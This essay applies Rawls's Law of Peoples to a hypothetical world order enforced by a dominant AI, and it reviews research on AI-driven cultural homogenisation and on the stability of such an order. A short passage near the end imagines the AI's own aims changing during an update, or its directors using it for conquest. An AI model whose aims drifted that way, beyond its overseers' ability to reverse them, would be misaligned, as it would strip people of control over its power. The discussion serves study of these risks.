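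Money would not help people whose government kept food from them. Rawls regards preventable starvation as a sign that a government lacks concern for human rights, and he allows intervention in grave cases. The AI could escort food convoys past the army without replacing the government. It would have to stay until the famine ended, because soldiers could otherwise take the food once the convoys left.

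## Would societies left to govern themselves stay culturally different?

Under a minimal order, a society could keep its official religion, courts and constitution and still come to resemble every other society within a few generations. Its people might take up a foreign language and foreign ways of arguing, and lose interest in the religion, without anyone forcing them to. A minimal order protects differences between societies from force, but not from changes like these.

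### Change that nobody orders

For more than a century, Canada imposed cultural change on Indigenous children by sending them to residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. Cultural drift, by contrast, happens when people change their habits for their own reasons and nobody intends the overall result. In nineteenth-century Ireland, many Irish-speaking parents raised their children in English because it helped people find jobs and emigrate. Most of these parents just wanted to help their children. The change was not purely voluntary, though, because schools that taught in English added pressure, and famine killed or drove out many Irish speakers.

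AI could cause cultural drift in several ways. A few companies might supply the models that draft people's letters, teach their children and advise them about marriage, so the patterns in one model's output could spread across whole continents. The training data are mostly in English and a few other widely used languages, and contain far more about American weddings than about Yoruba ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that AI is changing which cultural traits appear, how people pass them on and which ones survive. People who want jobs or customers in the leading economy also have a reason to write as people there do. Young people tend to copy those with prestige, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, claims that traditions in some countries are already eroding as younger generations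 adopt global norms.

Models also increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a research review, warns that this can narrow their output towards a few dominant traits. It also describes experiments in which participants repeatedly rewrote one another's stories. AI-only groups started out the most diverse but then converged, and groups that mixed people and AIs overtook them in diversity. People who keep writing for themselves may therefore slow the narrowing.

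*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) treats the process as repeated averaging between writers and a model, where writers may share one model or each have their own. A simplified version shows why sharing matters. Suppose two societies are 100 units apart on some scale of style or belief, and each moves 5% of the way towards its model's output every year.

| Situation | Gap after 30 years |
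|---|---|
| Both use the same model, and no new differences arise | 21 |
| Both use the same model, and new differences add 2 units a year | 53 |
| Each uses a model that learns only from its own people, and no new differences arise | 100 |

In the first case, the gap after *t* years is 100 × 0.95^t. In the second, it never closes, because at 40 units the new differences replace the 5% that the model removes. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for a real society.

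### What AI does to people's writing

Most studies of this question convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and score how similar the lists are. The method is inexpensive but can mislead. One study had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit, an American discussion site, grew more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while progressives' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the same six million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that the measure mostly tracked length. When they replaced each comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the difference between the two camps remained. When they controlled for length, the difference disappeared. The researcher who had reported the effect withdrew it in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length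 Artifact* (2026). This result covers only two American political forums, so it doesn't show that AI leaves the world's cultures unchanged, but it is a good reason to distrust studies that compare texts of different lengths.

The models give rather uniform answers. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, put 390 open-ended questions in 13 languages to 23 freely downloadable models, 50 times each, and compared the results with about three human answers per question. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Shortening them barely changed the gap in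 similarity between one model's answers and those of a group of people, but Davey and colleagues report the comparison between different models on only one measure, so length may explain part of the smaller gap between different models and different people.

They also compare models with people within each language. The results suggest that someone in Japan hears less variety from models than from other Japanese speakers. They do not show that the models' answers in Japanese are becoming more American.

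The name "hivemind" comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended questions in English. When they asked a model the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. In their best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor example with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained many different images, and time was one of the least diverse of twelve topics.

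Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Two answers to one question share a subject and vocabulary, so they may score as similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 similarity threshold. But the pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the uniformity is probably real. Different prompts produced more variety, so users can partly remedy the uniformity themselves.

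Uniform models may not make people's work uniform. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that code entered in Kaggle programming contests had become more alike in its wording, but found no evidence that contestants were choosing more similar approaches. Two societies might likewise write in the same style and still disagree about religion. But code may be a poor guide to how societies would change, because contestants win by finding a better approach, while people who write letters gain little from being original.

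Some changes do affect meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' were larger and went in much the same direction. One model, told only to correct the grammar, reversed a claim that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. In a separate trial with 100 American writers, essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among heavy users of a model. But the writers chose how much to use it, so people with weak opinions may have used it more.

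The best evidence about writers from different cultures is a small experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. A randomly chosen group received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple program identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5% of the time for texts written with them. For the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

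The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans' moved towards theirs. An Indian who described Diwali without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family, while one who used it wrote about lights, sweets and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Length probably does not explain the result, since all the groups wrote texts of similar length. But the AI's suggestions made up about half of the average Indian text, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test how the participants wrote the next day. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) had found that a model's contributions made essays more alike, while the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This happened only with a model tuned on human feedback, and not with an untuned one, so the narrowing depends partly on how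 companies train their models.

Larger studies outside the laboratory find small effects. According to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), papers from other countries moved closer to American scientific English after ChatGPT's release, by about 0.5% in engineering and 0.2% in the social sciences. Scientists already write for an international readership, so even a large change in their prose would be weak evidence of a change in how families talk at home.

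### Do people's values follow?

A culture could survive a change of style more easily than a change in what its people care about. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, 2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed text. Those who talked to a model then gave more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones. The effect was small to moderate and nearly vanished by the next task. Participants moved in a common direction but did not become detectably more alike.

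The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Neither experiment can show how talking to the same tutor every day for ten years would affect a child.

If models do influence values, their own tendencies matter. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five of OpenAI's models ten questions from international value surveys. They placed the answers on a map of 107 countries whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. All five models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

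Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models, including Chinese ones. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten fell in its self-expressive half. But a friendlier or more combative prompt could move a model by as much as 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries. The evidence for a general tilt is therefore stronger than the evidence that a model resembles a particular country, such as the Netherlands. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds instead that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that built them, and that asking in another language generally makes no significant difference. If that is right, a Kenyan who writes in Swahili may still get American or Chinese assumptions. These studies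 measure models' answers, not people's beliefs, so they suggest how societies might drift but don't show that any society is drifting.

### Reasons to expect differences to last

Users can correct some of the tilt. When Tao and colleagues told the later models which country to answer for, the answers moved closer to the survey results in 71–81% of countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar gains for many countries with models that anyone can download. This helps people who know about the problem and can instruct the model, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who use an autocomplete feature usually cannot give it instructions.

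Governments are also paying for their own models. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes state-funded "sovereign" models as a response to dependence on foreign ones. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained on more than 1,000 languages.

Cheap translation weakens one of the strongest pressures towards a common language. The Irish parents had to choose between a language that led to jobs and one that did not. Parents today have less reason to give up the family's language if their child can use a translator to read foreign textbooks and write to foreign customers. But translation also brings more foreign entertainment and advice into that language, so it may preserve the language better than it preserves the culture.

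Small languages have recovered before. In the Basque Autonomous Community in Spain, the share of people over 15 who speak Basque rose from about 24% in 1991 to 36% in 2021, largely because many children now go to Basque-language schools. Government support does not always work so well. In Wales, where schools also teach Welsh, the share of people who said they could speak it fell from about 21% in 2001 to 18% in 2021.

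Earlier media raised similar fears. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, in *The Power of TV* (2009), found that after cable television reached Indian villages, women there became less likely to prefer sons or to say that a husband may beat his wife. So a new medium can change values within a few years. Yet Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), found from World Values Survey data on 76 countries that values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, while satellite television and the internet were spreading. The divergence was especially large between rich Western countries and the rest, although neighbouring countries grew more alike.

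This is the strongest evidence against a quick worldwide convergence, because it covers whole countries over four decades. But surveys about obedience, religion and tolerance can miss the loss of a language or a style of music. The evidence also may not apply to AI, because television sent everyone the same programme and couldn't respond to viewers, while a model can tutor each child separately. The record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of sameness, but the next forty years could be different.

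### Is drift a wrong?

Rawls distinguishes two kinds of neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A government is neutral in aim if it does not design its institutions to favour one religion or philosophy. It is neutral in effect only if its institutions leave every way of life with as many followers as before. Rawls thinks neutrality of effect is impossible, since any institutions make some ways of life easier to pass on than others. He agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that no social world is without loss. If a religion loses its followers under fair institutions, Rawls thinks this may be regrettable but is not unjust.

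By this standard, a thin order could be fair even if some cultures faded under it. Suppose young people in Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary Muslim country, talk to foreign AI models for forty years and then decide that non-Muslims should be able to hold high office. The country's religious minorities would certainly welcome this, and Rawls probably would too, since he hoped decent societies would reform themselves.

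But Rawls's argument depends on the institutions being fair. If the enforcer blocks any system that might rival it, and only one country's companies are allowed to build the best models, then the order helps determine whose habits spread, as well as who grows rich. Founders could not call the result a side effect of free choices if people had only one model to choose.

Rawls's advice on foreign policy adds a second limit. In §11.3 he says liberal governments should not pay decent societies to become more liberal, because self-determination is an important good for a people and foreign policy should not even appear coercive. A company that sells a model with liberal habits does not break this rule, and neither does a customer who prefers it. A government would break it by offering poor countries cheap AI on condition that their schools adopted its values. Cheap AI with no stated conditions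 is a harder case, because the donor may still know what the model will teach.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka is more willing to use incentives. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) he argues that liberals should not impose their principles on other nations but may offer inducements for reform, as the European Community did when former communist countries wanted to join. He also argues that liberals should care about cultures because people choose how to live from the options their culture makes available and meaningful, so losing it can leave them less free. This "context of choice" can survive great changes in what people choose. In the 1960s French-speaking Quebec quickly became much less Catholic but kept its language and institutions. On this view, Kazanistan would still have its culture if it opened its high offices. But if its schools, courts and newspapers gave up its language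 because no good AI model could use it, its people would lose something that liberals should help to protect.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, denies that people need a culture of their own in this sense. In "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992), he describes someone of Irish descent in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This person has plenty of meaningful options from many places. Waldron adds that cultures have always borrowed from one another, and that protecting one from change may turn it into a museum piece.

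He is right that mixing cultures is not a loss in itself, but his example depends on societies different enough to produce Chinese cooking and Italian opera. If everyone learned to cook and sing from the same few models, later generations might have less to mix. A defender of mixed cultures therefore has a reason to worry about uniform models, even if he does not want to keep any particular culture pure.

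How people's values change also matters. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse after reflection from one caused by outside pressure or manipulation. The young people of Kazanistan might change their minds because they have heard what it is like to be a Christian there, or because every AI model left out the best arguments for the old rule. The law would be the same in both cases, but only the first change would clearly be their own. This test is hard to apply to a whole society, because a person whose values have drifted will often endorse the new ones. People could use it best while the change is under way, by comparing models and hearing from those who disagree.

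Cultural drift wrongs nobody if people could endorse it in this way, with real alternatives available. It becomes objectionable when someone secretly steers it or when the order's rules have removed the alternatives.

### Which remedies would make the order thicker?

Local control of models fits a thin order best. The charter could allow every society to train and run its own models up to the level at which the enforcer would treat them as rivals. The enforcer would need no new powers, since it would have to inspect advanced AI anyway. Each government could then choose to require local models in schools, as Canada requires commercial radio stations to play a share of Canadian music. The order would become somewhat thicker if the charter also made the leading countries share computing power or advanced models, but small countries might not be able to afford good models otherwise.

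A national model could still make people within the country more alike. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) compares ten models with people in ten countries and finds that models tend to exaggerate how much a society agrees, even when they match its majority view. A government could make this worse by training a model to present the official religion as the only local tradition. Davey and colleagues also find that a model's answers tend to be more uniform, relative to people's, in the languages it handles best. Improving a model's Basque might therefore help the language while narrowing the range of what people write in it.

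Training for cultural fit has technical limits too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) found that adjusting models along one of the two axes of the values map sometimes also moved them along the other. A government that wanted a more traditional model might also get one whose answers favored self-expression less.

Communities could avoid some of these dangers by building their own tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from volunteers in ten days, used it to build a speech-recognition system, and kept control of the recordings. Minorities inside a nonliberal state would need their government's permission to do the same, and a minimal charter would not secure it.

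Limits on persuasion would make the order least minimal if they required the enforcer to judge political and religious speech. A narrower rule could forbid governments from secretly instructing exported models to change foreigners' values. The enforcer would then judge instructions rather than conversations, although it would still have to inspect every exported model. Importing countries could do much of this themselves by refusing models whose instructions the developers would not publish. They could also make developers tell users which values a model tends to favour. Telling people about an AI's values makes them rely on it less, according to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

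Subsidies for schools, translators, writers and recordings in small languages need no enforcer if each country pays for its own. They are probably the best first step, because the Basque case shows they can work and they don't force anyone to stay traditional. Poor countries would need outside money, which raises Rawls's warning about incentives. A fund that paid according to the number of speakers or pupils would let each society decide the content. If donors could choose which traditions deserved support, they would gain the influence over decent peoples that Rawls wanted liberal governments to give up.

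## Would the order last, and for what reasons?

Everything a minimal order protects, from a small country's borders to its language, is safe only while the order lasts. Rawls wanted a lasting peace, but he also cared why its members kept it, because a peace based on fear can end once they are no longer afraid.

### Two kinds of stability

In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended decades of religious war in France. It let Protestants worship in many places and keep soldiers in dozens of towns. By 1629 the crown had broken their military power, and in 1685 Louis XIV, who no longer had a Protestant army to fear, revoked the edict. Rawls calls this kind of peace a modus vivendi (§5.1), which each side keeps only as long as the balance of forces makes it worthwhile.

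Rawls contrasts it with "stability for the right reasons", which rests partly on the members' allegiance to the principles themselves. Peoples acquire this allegiance through what he calls moral learning. As they keep the rules for some time and see that the others intend to keep them too, they come to trust one another. They also find that the rules benefit them, and eventually they accept them as an ideal of conduct.

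Moral learning can start from self-interest. In §15.5 Rawls says that peoples may first want their neighbours to be well-ordered simply because such neighbours are not dangerous. After years of working together in shared institutions, they may come to care about one another and make sacrifices for each other. He notes that religious toleration also began as a modus vivendi between hostile faiths and only later became a moral principle. But he thinks people learn such attitudes best through institutions they share in daily life, so the process is weaker between distant cultures.

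Rawls also draws on the French sociologist Raymond Aron, who distinguished three kinds of peace. Under peace by power, the strength of one or more states deters the others from attacking. Under peace by impotence, each side could destroy the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could. Under peace by satisfaction, no state wants to gain territory or resources, spread its institutions, or enjoy the pride of ruling others. Aron thought peace by satisfaction would last only if it included every society.

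### The democratic peace and its gap

Rawls's evidence that satisfied societies exist is the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely or never fight one another. In §5.4 he writes that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800. In an early test in 1964, Dean Babst examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments.

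The pattern of peace between democracies has held up well, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain it away. It would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs, according to *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a research brief from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab. Chiba and Gartzke's *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* (2021) points out that the same conditions may nonetheless produce both democracy and peace. Gartzke had argued earlier that rich countries with open financial markets seldom fight because they have little to gain from conquest and have other ways to settle disputes.

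Rawls expects peace to be most secure among democracies that also provide fair opportunities, a decent distribution of income, work for those who need it, basic health care and public funding of elections. If two democracies did fight, he would expect to find that some of these conditions were missing. That makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because every real democracy falls short on some of them.

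The larger problem for a worldwide order is that the finding covers only pairs of democracies. Fewer than half of the countries in V-Dem's data are democracies, so fewer than a quarter of all possible pairs consist of two democracies. Democracies do fight other kinds of state, and some studies find that they start such conflicts.

Rawls assumes that decent peoples would be as peaceful as liberal ones, but does not show it. In *The Democratic Peace is Not Democratic*, Riker (2009) tries to supply the missing argument and concludes that decent societies would pose no special threat to stability. In *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, Förster (2012) examines which explanations of the democratic peace could apply to them. Rulers who must consult many groups before a war will decide slowly, so their neighbours need not fear a surprise attack. Rulers used to answering objections at home may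 also be more willing to negotiate abroad.

Förster then looked for real cases and found only three countries that roughly qualified: Oman, Qatar and Singapore. The advisory councils in Oman and Qatar could not discuss foreign policy, so they could hardly have delayed a war. She calls the theory well-founded but the evidence rather weak. Three small countries form only three pairs, and Singapore would be unlikely to fight the other two under any form of government. Democracy Action Lab reports that a 2021 study by David Altman, Federico Rojas-de-Galarreta and Francisco Urdinez found that similar regimes alone do not keep two states at peace, while higher levels of democracy make disputes less likely.

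Many members of an AI-enforced order would be autocracies that are neither liberal nor decent, so its founders could not count on peace by satisfaction and would have to begin with peace by power.

### A peace without a balance of forces

Aron distinguished three kinds of peace based on power: equilibrium, hegemony and empire. Under hegemony, one power is so superior that dissatisfied states lose hope of changing anything by force, but it does not absorb them. This is close to a minimal order under a dominant AI, except that a human hegemon has rivals that may catch up, whereas the AI is supposed to stop any rival from appearing.

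Such an order would survive any shift in power among its members, so it would not be a modus vivendi in the usual sense. The AI could still stop a country that doubled its army or protect one that lost half its wealth. In this respect the order would be as steady as one that is stable for the right reasons, even if no government believed in its rules. But it would depend entirely on the AI's superiority and aims, whereas an order based on allegiance has support in many separate societies.

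An order can rest on both force and allegiance. Rawls says only that stability for the right reasons rests "in part" on allegiance. In *A Theory of Justice* he accepted that even a just society needs some coercion, because honest citizens want assurance that others will not take advantage of them. Most people have reasons not to kill besides fear of the police. Societies under a dominant AI might likewise refuse to invade their neighbours because they think invasion is wrong. But an outside observer could not distinguish them from societies that refrained only because they expected to fail.

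### When does breaking a rule pay?

A simple model shows when the difference would matter. A state gains *G* if it breaks a rule and succeeds, and loses *L* if the AI stops it, which happens with probability *p*. Its expected gain from breaking the rule is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, so a purely self-interested state complies when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 5, it complies when the chance of being stopped is above two-thirds.

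Some states also care about the rule itself. If such a state regards breaking the rule as a loss of *V*, whether or not the violation succeeds, it complies whenever *V* is greater than the expected gain. The last column of the table assumes that *V* is spread evenly from 0 to 5 across the world's states.

| Chance of being stopped | Expected gain from breaking the rule | Who breaks it if nobody values it | Who breaks it if values vary from 0 to 5 |
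|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −4.85 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 70% | −0.5 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 60% | 1 | Everyone | One state in five |
| 50% | 2.5 | Everyone | Half of all states |
| 30% | 5.5 | Everyone | Everyone |

While the AI is clearly dominant, everyone obeys whether or not they feel any allegiance to the order. If no one does, complete obedience turns into complete disobedience almost at once as the AI's power declines. With some allegiance, the order weakens gradually, which would give its members time to notice the trouble and respond.

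The model also shows that a peacekeeper that avoids punishment must be very reliable. The night watchman only disables an invader's tanks, so the invader loses little if it fails. If this loss, *L*, falls from 5 to 0.5, a self-interested state complies only when the chance of being stopped exceeds 95%.

Real states differ in *G* and *L*, and their leaders may gain from an attack that harms their country. Leaders also act on what they believe *p* to be. If nobody had challenged the AI for fifty years, a government might badly misjudge how strong the AI still was.

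### Could certain enforcement prevent moral learning?

If allegiance matters only when the AI weakens, societies would need to develop it while the AI is still strong. Research on "crowding out" gives one reason to doubt that they would. Crowding out occurs when a reward or penalty weakens people's other reasons for doing something.

The best-known example is a study of parents who collected their children late from day care. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten Israeli day-care centres for 20 weeks. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents for being late. More parents then came late, and their number did not fall again after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents who had seen lateness as imposing on a teacher began to treat the fine as the price of a service.

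Later research makes crowding out look less common than this study suggests. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to replicate the result with online surveys and did not find the same increase, though people may answer a survey differently from how they behave. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. On average, payments increased conservation and did not reduce it after they ended.

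Crowding out happens in some settings. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in a replication database, records a successful 2024 replication of a 2017 study of the effect. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review of the field, concludes that the effect depends on context and that incentives often work.

None of these studies tested governments. Parents could pay the day-care fine and pick up their children late, but paying would not let a government invade if a dominant AI always stopped invasions. A weak enforcer that only fined aggressors would be more likely to lead rich countries to treat the fine as the price of aggression.

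A more serious worry is that if enforcement were certain, peoples would lose the evidence they need to trust one another. In Rawls's account, each people has to see that the others intend to keep the rules. Suppose a government thinks its neighbour is equally likely to be honest, and so never attack, or to be an opportunist with a 10% chance of attacking in any year when nothing stops it. After 20 years of peace without an enforcer, the government can be about 89% sure that its neighbour is honest. With an enforcer that deters every opportunist, even an opportunist would have kept the peace, so the government is still only 50% sure.

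Laboratory experiments by the psychologist Laetitia Mulder and colleagues in 2006 suggest the same thing. When the researchers introduced penalties for not cooperating and later removed them, participants trusted one another less than people in groups that had never had penalties. The penalties had apparently led participants to think that others cooperated only because of them.

The contrary view is that people can trust one another only once they feel safe. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, uses the philosopher Thomas Pogge's idea of an "assurance problem", in which a people willing to keep fair rules may stop because it fears that others will break them. A people that has to worry about survival cannot give priority to its own values. She argues that allowing peoples to enforce the rules would remove this fear and make a peace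 based on shared values more stable.

Western Europe after 1945 gives this view some support. France and West Germany, which had fought repeatedly, placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the early 1950s, when American troops protected both. Within a few decades hardly anyone in either country expected another war. The two countries were also democracies with growing trade, so American protection was not the only cause. But they could learn to trust each other partly because either could have broken its promises about coal, steel or farm prices without starting a war or causing American troops to intervene.

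A thin order would leave governments similar chances to learn whether they can trust one another. If the AI enforced only rules about invasion, mass killing and the most dangerous technologies, governments would still have to decide for themselves whether to honour treaties on fishing, debts, rivers and refugees, and others could learn a good deal from those decisions. Enforcing every treaty would remove most of this evidence, so moral learning is another reason to keep the list of rules short. A government that honours a fishing treaty might not respect its neighbour's territory, but its choice to honour the treaty is better evidence of its intentions than obedience to a rule that nobody can break.

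### Is a modus vivendi good enough?

Some philosophers think Rawls's standard for peace is too demanding. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British philosopher John Gray defends toleration as a means for different ways of life to coexist, rather than as a step toward everyone agreeing on the best one. He believes that there are many good ways to live, that some of them conflict, and that people cannot rank them all by reason. People who disagree about justice can still want to avoid war, and Gray does not consider an agreement based on that wish a failure. But he thinks a stable regime is legitimate only if it protects people from a few great evils.

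John Horton, another British philosopher, adds that people accept political arrangements for mixed reasons. Someone may support a peace settlement from fear, habit, a sense of fairness and a wish to get on with her life, and she may not know which reason matters most. This makes Rawls's contrast look too sharp. Fabian Wendt, a German philosopher, defines a modus vivendi as institutions that let people live in peace despite their conflicts, that those people accept as second-best, and that meet some minimal moral standards.

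These philosophers make a good case that a minimal order could be valuable even if many members never believed in its principles. A government that stays at peace because it prefers trade to a war it can't win still spares its neighbours' lives. Audard suggests that Rawls needs to clarify how peace relates to justice, even if that brings him "dangerously close to political realism", the view that states mostly pursue power and security.

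But both Horton and Wendt want the parties to accept the arrangement in some sense. A government that agreed to the AI's charter after bargaining over its terms could be said to have accepted a second-best arrangement, while one that suddenly found a foreign AI controlling its airspace would only have submitted. Their defence therefore works much better for an enforcer that governments create together than for one that a single government imposes.

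McKittrick-Sweitzer argues that any modus vivendi is inherently unstable. In her example, an imaginary country called Haplessburg joins one because it lacks natural resources and wants protection from attack. It gradually loses power until it is too dependent on the arrangement to leave, even when membership no longer benefits it. It may then start a war out of desperation, or stronger countries may attack first because they expect it to.

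Her example shows that a modus vivendi can break down, not that every one must. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years while sharing few political principles. An enforcer would also remove the last step in her story, since neither Haplessburg nor its neighbours could successfully go to war, but it would not remove the earlier steps. Haplessburg might remain poor and dependent under a peace it could not escape, and its government would have a strong reason to welcome any sign that the AI was failing.

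McKittrick-Sweitzer would let other countries intervene, by sanctions or in grave cases by force, against states that impose unjust inequalities on others. That might give Haplessburg a reason to support the order. But if the AI were the one to intervene, it would have to judge whether trade deals were fair, which would make the order much less minimal. A fund for poor countries and fair access to advanced technology could reduce the resentment without requiring the AI to judge trade deals.

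### How could it end?

**The AI's lead could erode.** Inspectors might miss a rival system, or a new kind of weapon might work against the enforcer's machines. Shared allegiance would reduce the number of governments that wanted to build a rival and might lead people inside secret projects to report them, though it would not stop the technology from improving. It could also preserve the peace after the AI's lead had eroded. In the model, states that value the rule at more than 2.5 keep it even when the AI stops only half of all attacks.

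If peaceful states had given up their armies because the AI protected them, an aggressive state with even a modest force could conquer several of them before they rearmed. Allegiance to the order would therefore help most if countries kept some defences and promised to protect one another. These defences might frighten neighbours if the AI weakened, so the safest ones would be hard to use for conquest, such as fortifications and short-range air defences.

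**The AI's directors could change their aims.** A new leader might use the AI to take territory or impose a religion. The societies under the AI could not prevent this by believing in the rules, since they could not resist. The directors would have to believe in the rules, and so would the officials and citizens able to stop them. Rawls hopes that a people's sense of justice will restrain its government, but this is weaker protection here than in an ordinary democracy, because a director whose AI carries out orders depends on few people who could refuse them.

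If the AI follows a charter and has no human director, the equivalent danger is that its own aims change, perhaps during an update. Human allegiance would help only if the people responsible for the update noticed the change and could still reverse it. Otherwise protection has to come from how developers built the AI.

**The AI's remit could grow until little toleration was left.** Governments might ask it to stop a cruel punishment in one country and an unfair election in another, until it had remade every nonliberal society. Peace would continue throughout, so many people might not realise that the tolerant order had ended. A strong belief in basic rights could even speed up this growth, because people who care about victims will want the AI to help them.

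Only allegiance to the limits as well as the protections would prevent it. Liberal citizens would have to oppose using the AI against a decent people even when they thought that people's laws unjust and the AI could change them quickly. This is what Rawls means by toleration, and it is harder to learn than opposition to war because almost everyone benefits from not being invaded, while the benefits of restraint towards another society go mostly to others. Nonliberal societies would have to show restraint too, for instance by not asking the AI to suppress criticism of their religion abroad.

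**A member society could turn aggressive.** Allegiance to the order would prevent this as long as it lasted, but the next generation might not share it. Germany was a democracy when it signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact against war in 1928. Hitler came to power less than five years later, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. A dominant AI would protect such a country's neighbours much better than a shared belief that the country had abandoned.

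A country can also coerce another without attacking it. McKittrick-Sweitzer imagines a country that respects basic rights at home but threatens to invade its neighbour unless the neighbour hands over its natural resources for nothing. She thinks Rawls's rules would protect the aggressor from intervention until it actually attacked. That is doubtful, because Rawls counts regimes that refuse to comply with the Law of Peoples as outlaws. Under a dominant AI the threat would not work anyway, since both countries would know that the invasion would fail. The aggressor could instead threaten to cut off supplies that its neighbour needs, and a charter that banned only force would not stop it.

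While the AI remains dominant and keeps to its charter, an aggressive member mainly endangers its own people. Such a member could end the order if the AI had already weakened or if the member helped direct it. A society losing its allegiance to the rules may show it first in matters the AI leaves alone, by breaking trade agreements or abandoning refugees at a border. That would give other governments some warning. If the society helped direct the AI, they would need to remove it from that role before it could use the AI against them.
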